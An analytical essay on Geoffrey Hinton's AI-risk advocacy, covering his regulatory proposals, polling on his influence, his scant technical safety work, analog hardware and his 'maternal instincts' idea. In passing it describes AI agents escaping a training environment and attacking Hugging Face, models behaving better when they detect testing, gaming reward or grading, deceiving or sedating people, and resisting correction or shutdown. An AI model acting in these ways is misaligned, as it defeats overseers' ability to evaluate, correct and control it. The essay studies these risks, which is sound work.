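In three and a half years Hinton went from having no solution to supporting several. He first endorsed making AI risk a global priority, then a share of research spending and legal duties for developers, then a conditional ban, and by September 2026 he was asking for independent evaluators to test models. His view of the risk changed much less than his proposals did. The later proposals are also more useful to legislators, who can write a law about testing but not about a global priority.

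Ma reports that Hinton told The Atlantic regulation should act like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Its purpose was "not to stop people getting rich by developing things". This is a sensible way to talk to senators who worry that rules will end the country's lead over China. But it conflicts with his support for slowing AI down. Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that he had joined those calls in mid-September, less than two weeks before the interview.

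The ban seems at first to fit better, because most uses of AI have nothing to do with superintelligence. Hospitals could still use AI to read scans, and offices could still use chatbots. If building superintelligence were a separate activity, like enriching uranium to weapons grade, a government could forbid it without restricting the rest of the industry.

It isn't clearly separate, however. Companies improve general-purpose models across many abilities at once, and the training that makes a model a better medical researcher may also make it a better hacker. To enforce a ban, a regulator would have to cap models' general ability. This would be like steering for a company well below the cap, but sooner or later it would be a hard brake for OpenAI or Anthropic.

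Hinton's comparison with medicines works better than the one with cars. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company normally tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then in three phases of trials on people, and submits the results to the FDA. The company may not sell the drug until it has convinced the agency that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The statement Hinton signed in 2025 calls for a prohibition with the same structure. Nobody may build superintelligence until developers can meet a safety standard and the public supports it, though the FDA doesn't require public support. On this reading, independent tests for today's models and a conditional ban on superintelligence are the same policy applied to different degrees of danger. The Sanders-Casar bill is harder to fit in because its ban is permanent, as if a drug agency refused ever to look at a trial. Hinton's public statements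 commit him to the conditional ban. If he also favours the permanent one, the comparison with drug approval doesn't support it.

The drug comparison has weaknesses too. The FDA mainly controls what reaches patients, but an AI system can do harm before anyone sells it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a training environment meant to contain them, so a test just before release would have come too late. The containment letter addresses this risk of harm before release and is probably the most important addition to Hinton's demands since 2025.

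Unlike a pill, a capable model may also work out that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. In that respect, it is less like the parole model in Hinton's example and more like the human official who knows that someone is watching. Evaluators can still measure whether a model is able to break into a computer, but it is much harder to establish that it never would.

### Who would gain from regulation

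These proposals have drawn suspicion about the industry's motives since 2023. Companies may benefit when people believe their products are powerful enough to end the world, and large ones may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which mostly applied to companies of their size, and this counts against the simplest version of the theory. A narrower suspicion fits their behaviour better, since big companies have been happy to sign general statements and voluntary accords but much less happy about duties that a court could enforce.

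Hinton's preference for independent evaluators is a fair answer to that, provided they are independent. Few people outside the leading companies know how to test the most advanced models, and many who do have worked for those companies or hope to. Drug regulation has long had a similar problem with staff who move between the agency and the manufacturers.

The damage to competition is a more serious problem. A required test costs about the same whatever the developer's size. A $20 million test would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $20 million run. Lawmakers can limit the damage with a threshold, as Wiener did at $100 million, and a threshold also answers Rand Paul's question about search engines. But it exempts cheap models, which was Newsom's complaint. A regulator can't completely satisfy both critics, but could base the threshold on what a model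 can do instead of what it costs.

A threshold would not help companies that publish their weights. Once other people have copies of a model, its developer can't shut all of them down or keep them cut off from the internet. Strict containment rules would therefore favour companies that keep their best models to themselves, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, over those that give them away. Hinton's critics are right about this effect, but he would accept the loss of competition because he thinks releasing the weights of large models is crazy.

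### What he says about Trump

In a Guardian interview published on 13 October, the same day as the containment letter, Hinton called US President Donald Trump "a corrupt, senile felon", as Constantin reports. He also said that Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" showed that the president understood "almost nothing" about AI.

These remarks were in character. Hinton had told the same newspaper in 2023 that he was a socialist, had appeared with Sanders at Georgetown, and had talked to Scientific American about how politics was undermining American science. His critics had attacked him for keeping quiet while Google pushed Gebru out, so they had little reason to complain when he spoke openly about someone much more powerful.

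Republicans may stop listening to Hinton. They controlled the Senate in the autumn of 2026, and no AI bill could get out of Cruz's committee without some of their votes. Some conservatives already shared his concern. Senator Kennedy had warned his colleagues about "the Terminator" and said that Congress would not get up off its "ice-cold lazy butts", and Bannon had signed the same call for a ban as Hinton. Such conservatives may now find it harder to cite Hinton, the most famous person who agrees with them.

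No senator is known to have turned against regulation because of the interview, and the Commerce Committee talks had stalled two weeks before it, so Hinton didn't cause that. But the insult gained him nothing. His criticism of Trump's grasp of AI was within his expertise and bore on policy. The rest was outside his expertise, and millions of people already express the same opinion. An international body on containment would need the US government's cooperation, because most of the leading AI companies are American, yet Hinton asked for that body and insulted the president on the same day.

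## Evidence on whether his warnings changed opinion

GPT-4, the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk all appeared within seven weeks of Hinton's resignation from Google, while millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. If the public became more worried about AI in spring 2023, any of these could be the reason.

Polls that asked similar samples the same question shortly before and after 1 May 2023 could show whether opinion changed around that date, but not whether Hinton caused the change. An experiment would provide stronger evidence if people read the same warning, some with Hinton's name on it and others with a different name or none. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the case for his influence depends on polls and on studies of other people's warnings.

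### Polls before and after he resigned

Comparable long-run polling on AI is rare, as Our World in Data points out, but a few pollsters repeated a question across the spring of 2023. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 2,400 American adults in mid-April how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and asked a similar number in early June. YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023), and asked 1,989 the same question in November (YouGov, 2023).

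The other comparisons have longer gaps. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned, though the wording was slightly different at first. In Britain, YouGov (2023) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* is by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the danger better known. The group asks about 300 Americans to name three possible causes of extinction, without offering a list, and counts how many mention AI.

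| Poll and answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US: worry "a fair amount" | 21% (April 2023) | 24% (June 2023) |
| YouGov, US: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) |
| Pew Research Center, US: more concerned than excited | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) |
| YouGov, Britain: chose robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction | 7% (February 2022) | 17% (about June 2023) |
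| Existential Risk Observatory, US: named AI unprompted | 12% (April 2023) | 15% (April 2024) |

The two large increases are in the polls with the earliest baselines. Pew's baseline dates from a couple of weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the British one from well before it. Little changed where the baseline is from April 2023, when people had already had months to get used to ChatGPT.

Rethink Priorities has the narrowest gap. Its researchers calculated that a random American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random American in April, where 50% would mean no difference, and they could not rule out that nothing had changed. Those seven weeks included Hinton's resignation, his interviews and the Statement on AI Risk, so the result limits the short-term effect of all three together. (Three percentage points is still about eight million American adults, if the change was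 real.)

However, Hinton was warning about extinction, while Rethink Priorities asked about everyday worries. YouGov's American question was much closer to his subject, and concern on that question fell slightly. His CBS interview also aired in March, before either April poll, so the baseline already includes any effect it had.

The Existential Risk Observatory's figure had risen from 7% to 12% between December 2022 and April 2023, which its researchers put down to coverage of ChatGPT. Over the next year it rose by only three more points. With samples of 350 and 300 people, the margin of error on that change is

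$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{350}+\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{300}} \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

so there may have been no increase at all. If Americans did become much more concerned in early 2023, as Pew's numbers imply, a good part of the change had probably happened before Hinton resigned.

The British result looks like stronger evidence that warnings changed opinion, because AI was the only cause of extinction that more people chose than in 2022. YouGov published the result about a week after Rishi Sunak responded to the Statement on AI Risk. But the share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetimes had not risen, and some respondents may have picked AI because it was in the news.

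### From the Nobel Prize to the agent incidents

Hinton's Nobel Prize was a second event that could have changed opinion, but most of the polls show no effect. Pew's figure was 51% two months before the announcement and 50% eight months after it. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race was down to 37% in March 2025, though it was back at 43% by June. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023 and only 31% in 2025. Attitudes softened during two years when Hinton was campaigning hard. They might have softened more without him, but a large and lasting effect should have shown up in these polls.

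Hinton's warnings may have raised awareness of the risk. The share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose from 15% in April 2024 to 24% in December 2025. People can know that some scientists fear extinction without worrying about it themselves, and Hinton, who is famous and repeated the idea for years, could plausibly have helped spread that knowledge. But the rise is hard to attribute to him because many others were repeating the idea too and the surveys were 20 months apart.

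By autumn 2026, concern was high on almost any measure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, taken on 24–28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that, in the same month, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure isn't comparable with YouGov's 43%, because Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", sets a much lower bar than YouGov's "will cause the end".

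The obvious rival explanation is that AI agents had spent the summer breaking into other organisations' systems. Quinnipiac's announcement opens by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents. The Existential Risk Observatory's figure jumped to 34% in 2026, and its report suggests that faster progress and what it calls the "rogue AI summer" were responsible. By then, more people were also giving warnings like Hinton's. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that even the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

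The incidents don't fully explain public opinion, however. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said this in February, months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the 64% in AP-NORC's September poll may not reflect any increase. Because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of its three main answers, the two polls can't show whether opinion changed over the summer.

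Changes in opinion also differed by political ideology. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This is roughly what one would expect if Hinton, a socialist who appears with Bernie Sanders, had been persuading people, or if liberals were reacting against President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down.

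The public also ranks the dangers differently from Hinton. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. Concern about AI does not necessarily affect how people vote. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all respondents put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

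### Experiments with warnings

An experiment on Hinton's name would be easy to design but would need a lot of people. Researchers could give everyone the same paragraph, attribute it at random to Hinton or to nobody, and then ask YouGov's question about the end of the human race. If about 46% of people would be concerned anyway ($p = 0.46$), and his name added 3 points ($d = 0.03$), the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect would be roughly

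$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} \approx 4{,}300$$

Existing studies are small. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 Americans one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% among those given no arguments, 61% among those told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and shown a quotation of their fears, and 60% among those also shown the critics' arguments. With about 330 people per version, the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. If the gap was real, either the leaders' standing or their fears could have caused it.

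The Existential Risk Observatory found larger effects that month. It gave each of seven groups of 50 Americans an article or video about extinction from AI, and average concern on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. Items from outlets that participants trusted, such as The Economist, generally raised concern more than those from Fox News. The researchers thought that the famous people and professors in some items might have helped, which is the study's closest link to Hinton's case. But the study had no control group, and participants answered the questions right after the article or video, so they could guess what the researchers hoped to see. The items also made different arguments, so the differences in their effects may not have come from the source alone.

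*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of Hinton's own story. The researchers questioned 815 Americans before and after they read about AI. Most read neutral explanations, but 97 read extracts from three articles about severe dangers, apparently including The New York Times's report of his departure. The extracts had a substantial effect on those readers' views. The study doesn't show how much of that effect was due to Hinton, because participants read the extracts together and nobody read them with his name removed.

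The experiment mainly tested whether it matters if a writer describes AI as though it were a person. Among readers of the neutral texts, it made little or no difference. Hinton's description of AI systems as "alien beings" may therefore do less in itself to alarm people than his critics fear, at least on a single reading.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), another small study, reports that the median estimate of the risk among 89 people rose from 50% to 70% at a public event on AI risk at Harvard in March 2026. Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates, but people who described themselves as experts did not. The audience was hardly typical of the public, since it had chosen to come and its median estimate was already 50%.

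The most direct evidence about messengers comes from focus groups in the summer of 2026. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, showed conservative and liberal Americans a script arguing that they should take catastrophic risk seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei did. Liberals found it fairly convincing but conservatives didn't, according to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The firm replaced the three names with an account of the Hugging Face attack for the second round. The revised script worked much better, and the risk that had sounded like conjecture now seemed real to both groups.

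The groups were small, and the firm also changed other parts of the script. Musk, Altman and Amodei are poor substitutes for Hinton because they sell the technology, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A scientist who has left the industry might be more persuasive. Still, the result suggests that one concrete incident can persuade people who aren't swayed by well-known names. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, so it may not have transformed public opinion by August.

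Participants in the first round supported all six safety policies they were shown, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, Hinton may be able to win support for testing AI without convincing people that it could take over.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Hinton's critics in AI ethics fear that warnings like his distract from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether this happens in individuals. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

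Newspapers and governments could still behave differently from readers, since front pages and parliamentary time are limited, but the available evidence on the press doesn't support the critics. In the Swedish articles examined in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coverage of short-term risks grew more after ChatGPT's release than coverage of long-term ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, likewise concludes that attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown.

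Neither work can show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Both also contain little evidence about research funding or who gets invited to advise ministers, the areas where Timnit Gebru and her colleagues had most to lose. The critics' complaint is much stronger about funding and advisory roles than about the public.

### What AI researchers think

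AI researchers are a harder test of Hinton's influence than the public because they can judge his argument for themselves. In the summer of 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of extinction risk was about 5 to 10% before Hinton's departure, according to Rethink Priorities' summary, and 5% afterwards. The share who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 48% in 2022 and between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording of the question.

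Researchers' fears hardly changed in a year that included ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Hinton's resignation, but their timelines shortened. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they gave the same odds for 2047. Hinton had concluded from the new chatbots that superintelligence was closer and that it was dangerous. His colleagues moved towards only the first conclusion, and the new systems are enough to explain this without any influence from Hinton.

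*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later study, found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, which suggests one reason for the disagreement. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case Hinton's efforts to publicise them could matter. But people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two effects. Some of the disagreement is about the technology itself. One respondent said that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all", a view that someone could hold even after hearing Hinton's whole case about subgoals.

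AI takeover, Hinton's main worry, has not become the profession's main worry. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, followed by the concentration of power, with 24%. Disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities each got about 22%. Hinton warns about most of these as well. The ranking doesn't mean that the experts reject his argument about takeover, because the short time limit favours dangers that people can already see.

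### People he moved and people he didn't

People's own accounts of why they changed their minds are weaker evidence than any of this, because people often misremember their reasons and politicians like to quote a Nobel laureate who agrees with them. There are also surprisingly few such accounts. Sanders has cited Hinton's risk estimates and arranged for him to speak to senators, but he doesn't appear to have said that Hinton changed his view. Yoshua Bengio, Hinton's most important ally, had helped with the pause letter before Hinton resigned, so the resignation can't have persuaded him to speak out.

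It is easier to name people Hinton failed to convince. By October 2023, Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, was accusing big technology companies of lying about the danger of extinction, in an Australian Financial Review article listed in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023). Ng later opposed the California bill that Hinton supported. Yann LeCun has known Hinton since the 1980s, so he is very unlikely to have missed Hinton's argument or underestimated him, but neither Hinton's campaign nor the agent incidents of 2026 changed LeCun's mind.

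## How much technical safety work he has done

People commonly describe Hinton as a late convert to AI safety who has done a great deal of advocacy and almost no research. Research here means technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. It doesn't include speeches, signed statements or advice to ministers, however useful they may be.

### His publications since May 2023

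Nearly everything Hinton has published since leaving Google either concerns policy or finishes an earlier project. The table combines the entries up to April 2026 on his page in dblp, an index of computer-science publications, with his Google Scholar list.

| Kind of work | Publication | First version |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | None | |
| Other technical research | An alternative to backpropagation (May 2023) | October 2022 |
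| | Generating discrete data with diffusion models (May 2023) | August 2022 |
| | Diagnosis from medical images (June 2023) | May 2022 |
| | Labelling every pixel in images and videos (October 2023) | October 2022 |
| Policy and opinion | Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 |
| | "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (*Science*, May 2024) | October 2023 |
| | Romanes Lecture, Oxford | 2024 |
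| | International AI Safety Report and two updates | January 2025 |

The four technical papers all appeared as preprints while he was at Google, and the final versions came out later because peer review takes months. His Google Scholar list overstates how much new work he did, since 14 of its 20 newest entries are patents or patent applications for old inventions. One patent from 2024, for a way of splitting a neural network across several processors, names the three men who built AlexNet in 2012. In his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Hinton lists one journal paper from after May 2023, the policy article in *Science*, and devotes a full page to his television warnings.

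The International AI Safety Reports are the closest Hinton has come to technical safety work, and the second update in 2025 was about technical safeguards. The reports summarise other people's research. The first has 96 authors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Hinton among 24 senior advisers, a useful role that involves reading drafts but not developing new methods.

Hinton did more safety-related research before he began to worry about superintelligence than he has since. Between 2017 and 2021 he co-wrote at least five papers on two problems that safety researchers also study. Three of them deal with adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a network. In one method, the network classifies a picture and then redraws it from its internal description of that class. If an attacker has caused the network to classify a cat as a dog, the redrawn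 dog will look little like the original photograph, which reveals the attack.

The other two papers are about making a model's decisions easier to follow. In 2017 Hinton and Nicholas Frosst, a colleague at Google, trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network, so that a person could trace each decision branch by branch. A later paper describes a model with a separate small network for each input, which would let a doctor see how much a patient's age contributed to a prediction.

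Frosst co-authored all five papers. None of them was about AI escaping human control, a danger Hinton still thought distant, but the common description leaves out this work.

### What he says about his role

Hinton doesn't claim to be doing research. He finds technical work harder than he used to and thinks he is too old for it. Zhao (2025) reports in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that he has also stopped taking students.

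Instead, he tells younger people to do it. When students in Toronto asked him for advice, he answered "Work on AI safety", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. He named Ilya Sutskever and two Toronto computer scientists, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, as researchers already working on it. He had given the same advice in a 2023 video and repeated it after winning the Nobel Prize, according to the University of Toronto.

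This is a sensible division of labour. Hinton told Zhao that perhaps 100 people in the world were working on ideas like his 20 or 40 years ago, and that hundreds of thousands of smart people are now looking for the next big idea. One more researcher in his late seventies would probably add little, but few scientists can get a senator to listen. The argument is weaker for safety research, which has far fewer people than AI as a whole. Hinton had also turned down Google's offer to let him work on safety there.

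### Hardware that can't pass on what it learns

Analog hardware is the one possible safety measure that grew out of Hinton's own research. At Google he worked on analog "mortal computers", which lose what they have learned when their hardware fails. His aim was to save electricity, and in his 2023 abstract for MIT he still presented low power use as their advantage. Hinton argues that digital minds are dangerous largely because they can copy themselves and pool what they learn. If he is right, hardware that prevents copying should make AI safer.

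A network on such hardware couldn't move itself to a rented server. Nobody could steal or publish its weights, and a thousand copies couldn't train on different subjects and average the results. Destroying the machine would permanently destroy everything the network had learned.

However, a single mortal machine could still be cleverer than people, form dangerous subgoals and talk its operators out of switching it off. It could also teach other machines, though slowly, or persuade someone to build a digital successor. Copying might also become possible if engineers could measure how each component behaves and compensate for the differences on a second chip. This would be laborious, but perhaps much easier than inventing the machine.

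Mortal machines would also make some safety work harder. Researchers can run a digital model thousands of times from the same starting point, change one thing at a time and restore an earlier version if training goes wrong. Each mortal machine would need its own tests, because a good result on one would be little evidence of how the next would behave.

The cost in performance would be large. Suppose 1,000 digital copies train together for 100 days. One machine working at the same speed would need

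$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 100}{365} \approx 274 \text{ years}$$

to get through the same data. A company could build one enormous analog machine instead, but Hinton himself says that no training method for analog hardware scales as well as backpropagation.

A company would also lose the main economic advantage of software, which is that it pays for training once and then makes as many copies as it likes. If training costs $T$ and the company runs $n$ copies, each copy's share is $T/n$. An analog machine has to bear the whole cost of its own training, $T_a$, so it is cheaper only if

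$$T_a < \frac{T}{n} + S$$

where $S$ is what the machine saves over its lifetime, mainly in electricity. With a training run of $1 billion and a million copies, $T/n$ is $1,000. The company would therefore have to train each analog machine for less than $1,000 plus the savings. It would also have to correct any fault separately in every machine.

Cheap, low-powered devices that each do a small job, like Hinton's imagined toaster, might pass this test, but the most capable systems, which are the ones he fears, almost certainly would not. A company that switched voluntarily would fall behind rivals that stayed digital, so the idea could work as a safety measure only if a law required the switch. None of the letters or bills Hinton has supported contains such a proposal.

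### "Maternal instincts"

Hinton's other suggestion is about what an AI wants. He said "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants" at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, on 12 August 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*. He told Zhao that technology executives imagine superintelligence as a brilliant assistant who does the work while they take the credit, like the captain in Star Trek who says "make it so". He thinks this arrangement is hopeless once the assistant is much smarter than the boss.

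Hinton again uses the example of a mother whose baby controls her. She can't bear its crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she cares about it. Evolution gave mothers these instincts, and Hinton wants engineers to build similar ones into AI so that it cares more about people than about itself. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could rewrite its own code to remove them. But he thinks it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their own instincts because they know the baby would suffer.

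The claim about self-modification is the strongest part of the proposal. An agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has, so one that cared about people would see that ceasing to care would hurt them. But an agent would protect bad goals for the same reason. If training produced something slightly different from care, such as a wish for people to be quiet and grateful, the machine would try to keep that too. Engineers would have to get the instinct right before the machine could resist correction.

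To train a maternal instinct, researchers would first have to turn "care" into something a program can score. A baby's crying works as a signal because mothers usually care about its cause as well as the noise. A mother who minded only the noise could wear earplugs instead of helping the baby. Similarly, a machine rewarded whenever people complained less could earn the reward by sedating or deceiving them.

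They would also have to decide whom the machine cares about. Hinton told Zhao that people's values conflict so badly that aligning AI with them is like drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. A mother with eight billion children, some of them at war with each other, would face the same problem. A baby also has limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed, but it doesn't choose where the family lives, and she overrules it all day for its own good. In Hinton's picture, people would never grow up and make their own decisions as real babies do.

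Some human mothers neglect or harm their children, so even evolved maternal instincts sometimes fail. Hinton answers that the other AI mothers would control a rogue one. This could work if they failed independently. If each of 100 separately trained mothers had a 1% chance of turning out badly, the good ones would almost certainly outnumber the bad. But copying, which makes digital minds powerful, would weaken this safeguard. If the 100 mothers were copies with the same weights, they would share the same faults, and there would be a 1% chance that all of them were bad.

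Hinton hasn't offered a method for carrying out his mother-child proposal. He said at Ai4 that it wasn't clear to him how engineers could do it, but that researchers had to work on it, according to Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He told Zhao that he had held the view for only a few months, that others had thought of it before, and that he hadn't read all the literature. Asked in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered "Not really", as quoted in Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026).

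Balogh, who works at Semmelweis University in Hungary, has since made the most direct attempt to build something like it. He reverses the roles: a "mother" network brings up a "child" network to care about people. In his small simulated world, people sometimes get thirsty and ask for water, which may be clean or poisoned. The child can give them the water, replace it, or carry on with its own task, which earns it a reward. The mother blocks harmful actions until it is removed at the end of the upbringing, and the child learns to reproduce the mother's judgements.

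From then on, the child scores each possible action $a$ in situation $s$ with a number $g(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, which measures how acceptable the action is for the people it affects. Only actions that score at least ½ are allowed, and among those the child picks the one it values most for itself:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a:\, g(s,a)\, \ge\, 1/2} x(s,a)$$

Here $x(s,a)$ is the child's own value for the action. If no action scores at least ½, the child must choose from those with the highest score. Suppose someone has asked for water, the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Handing over the water scores 0. Carrying on with its own task scores 0.2, because the child would then have no time to help safely. Replacing the water scores 1, so the child must do that, however much it would enjoy its own task.

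A gentler rule would multiply the child's own value by the score. A harmful action worth 100 to the child, with a score of 0.2, would still count as 20 and outrank a kind action worth 3. Balogh proves that a large enough reward can always override such a rule, but not the strict veto. In a second simulated world, where the child prepares a reply before saying it, the protected networks produced no harmful words in all 270 conversations.

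Balogh's results are sound for the worlds he built, but those worlds are tiny. The version with water has only 27 kinds of situation, and he defined harm in advance, which nobody knows how to do for real life. He found support for Hinton's view that ability and care can be separate, but has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep its conscience. His veto blocks what the child would otherwise do, which makes it closer to the restraints that Hinton expects a superintelligence to get around than to a mother who doesn't want to harm her baby.

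In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) studied the related question of whether neural networks can develop something like mirror neurons, the brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another act. Wyrick suggests that such patterns could support cooperation but doesn't test Hinton's proposal.

### Objections to AI mothers

The day after Hinton's talk, Fei-Fei Li told CNN that his was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. She objects mainly to the future Hinton describes, so her objection would still apply if engineers knew how to build the AI mothers. Egan reports that Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred collaboration between people and AI to instilling human values in it.

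Hinton's general reply to anyone who wants people to stay in charge is that much smarter systems will find ways around them. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said at the conference. The argument is also a fairly good answer to Shear, because a partner who is far more capable may not need to keep collaborating. But it leaves out the option of not building superintelligence. Two months later Hinton signed a call to prohibit it, so he evidently thinks outcomes other than those two are worth considering.

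In 2023, before Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts, Yann LeCun told Rothman that it would be "relatively easy" to design AI systems with objectives that match people's, which would make such instincts unnecessary. No one has since worked out a method for creating them, which suggests that LeCun was too optimistic. It is equally a problem for Hinton, whose most hopeful scenario depends on such a method.

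To organise the research, Hinton proposed to Zhao that each country could have an institute with access to its own most advanced AI, where researchers would test ways of making it not want to take over. They would share the methods that worked without revealing how the AI was built. This would be practical if kindness and intelligence are separate, as he believes, but a method may depend on details of the model that a country wants to keep secret.

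### Lectures, money and students

Hinton has also tried to find an audience for safety researchers. He and the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto organisation, founded the Hinton Lectures, a yearly public series on AI safety. The Global Risk Institute (2024) announced the first series on the day he won the Nobel. A committee that included Hinton, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Roger Grosse chose the speaker, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In 2025 Owain Evans spoke about models that deceive people or sabotage their work, according to the Global Risk Institute's *The Hinton Lectures™*.

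Paul Christiano, who developed the technique of training AI from human feedback while at OpenAI, gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto on three evenings from 9 to 11 November. He spoke about alignment, control of self-improving AI, and governance. Hinton introduced the first lecture and joined a conversation after the last, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Colin Raffel, who had worked with Hinton on adversarial images, was on the first evening's panel.

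*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). This problem is also the main obstacle to training a machine to care.

The lectures are named after Hinton, and he helped choose the speakers and attract an audience, but he didn't cause the research the lectures describe. Christiano has been writing and speaking about alignment for more than a decade, starting well before Hinton changed his mind.

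Hinton also co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, a Canadian charity that organises the lectures. Grosse and Duvenaud sat on its board with him in 2024, according to WhatsYourTech.ca's *AI Risks and Rewards in the Hinton Lecture Spotlight* (2024). The charity's stated aims include research, but the three programmes on its website are the lectures, a journalism award and an AI Safety Week, all mainly for the public.

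The largest known gift connected with his safety work was also for advocacy. In January 2026 the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) announced that the Good Ventures foundation had given US$700,000 to support Hinton as an "ambassador for AI safety". The money goes through the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, where Grosse holds a chair and traces unexpected AI behaviour to the training data behind it. But the institute was founded in 2019, and both it and the chair are named after other donors. Hinton isn't known to have paid for safety research himself, and he gave his Nobel money to other causes.

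Grosse credits Hinton with making the risks more visible and harder for sceptics to dismiss. Grosse is well placed to judge because he works on Anthropic's alignment team, but he and Hinton sit on the same board, so he isn't neutral. The added visibility may well have drawn students and money into the field, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

Sutskever has done more in AI safety than any of Hinton's other former students. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, led a team there on controlling superintelligence, and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Hinton told Zhao that OpenAI began with an emphasis on safety but gave it fewer and fewer resources, and that its best safety researchers left. Hinton taught Sutskever about neural networks but can hardly take credit for his interest in safety, since OpenAI made safety part of its purpose eight years before Hinton's warning. Others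 who worked with Hinton took the opposite view, including LeCun, who was his postdoctoral researcher, and Aidan Gomez, who wrote a paper with him in 2019 and dismissed fears of extinction in 2023.

Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, started his own research programme and in 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that designs safer kinds of AI.

The usual description of Hinton as having done "almost no research" is accurate for the years since May 2023, and even a little generous, because he has published no new technical safety work in that time. It is less fair to his career as a whole because it ignores his papers on adversarial images and on models that people can follow. Hinton says much the same about himself, so he is not hiding it.
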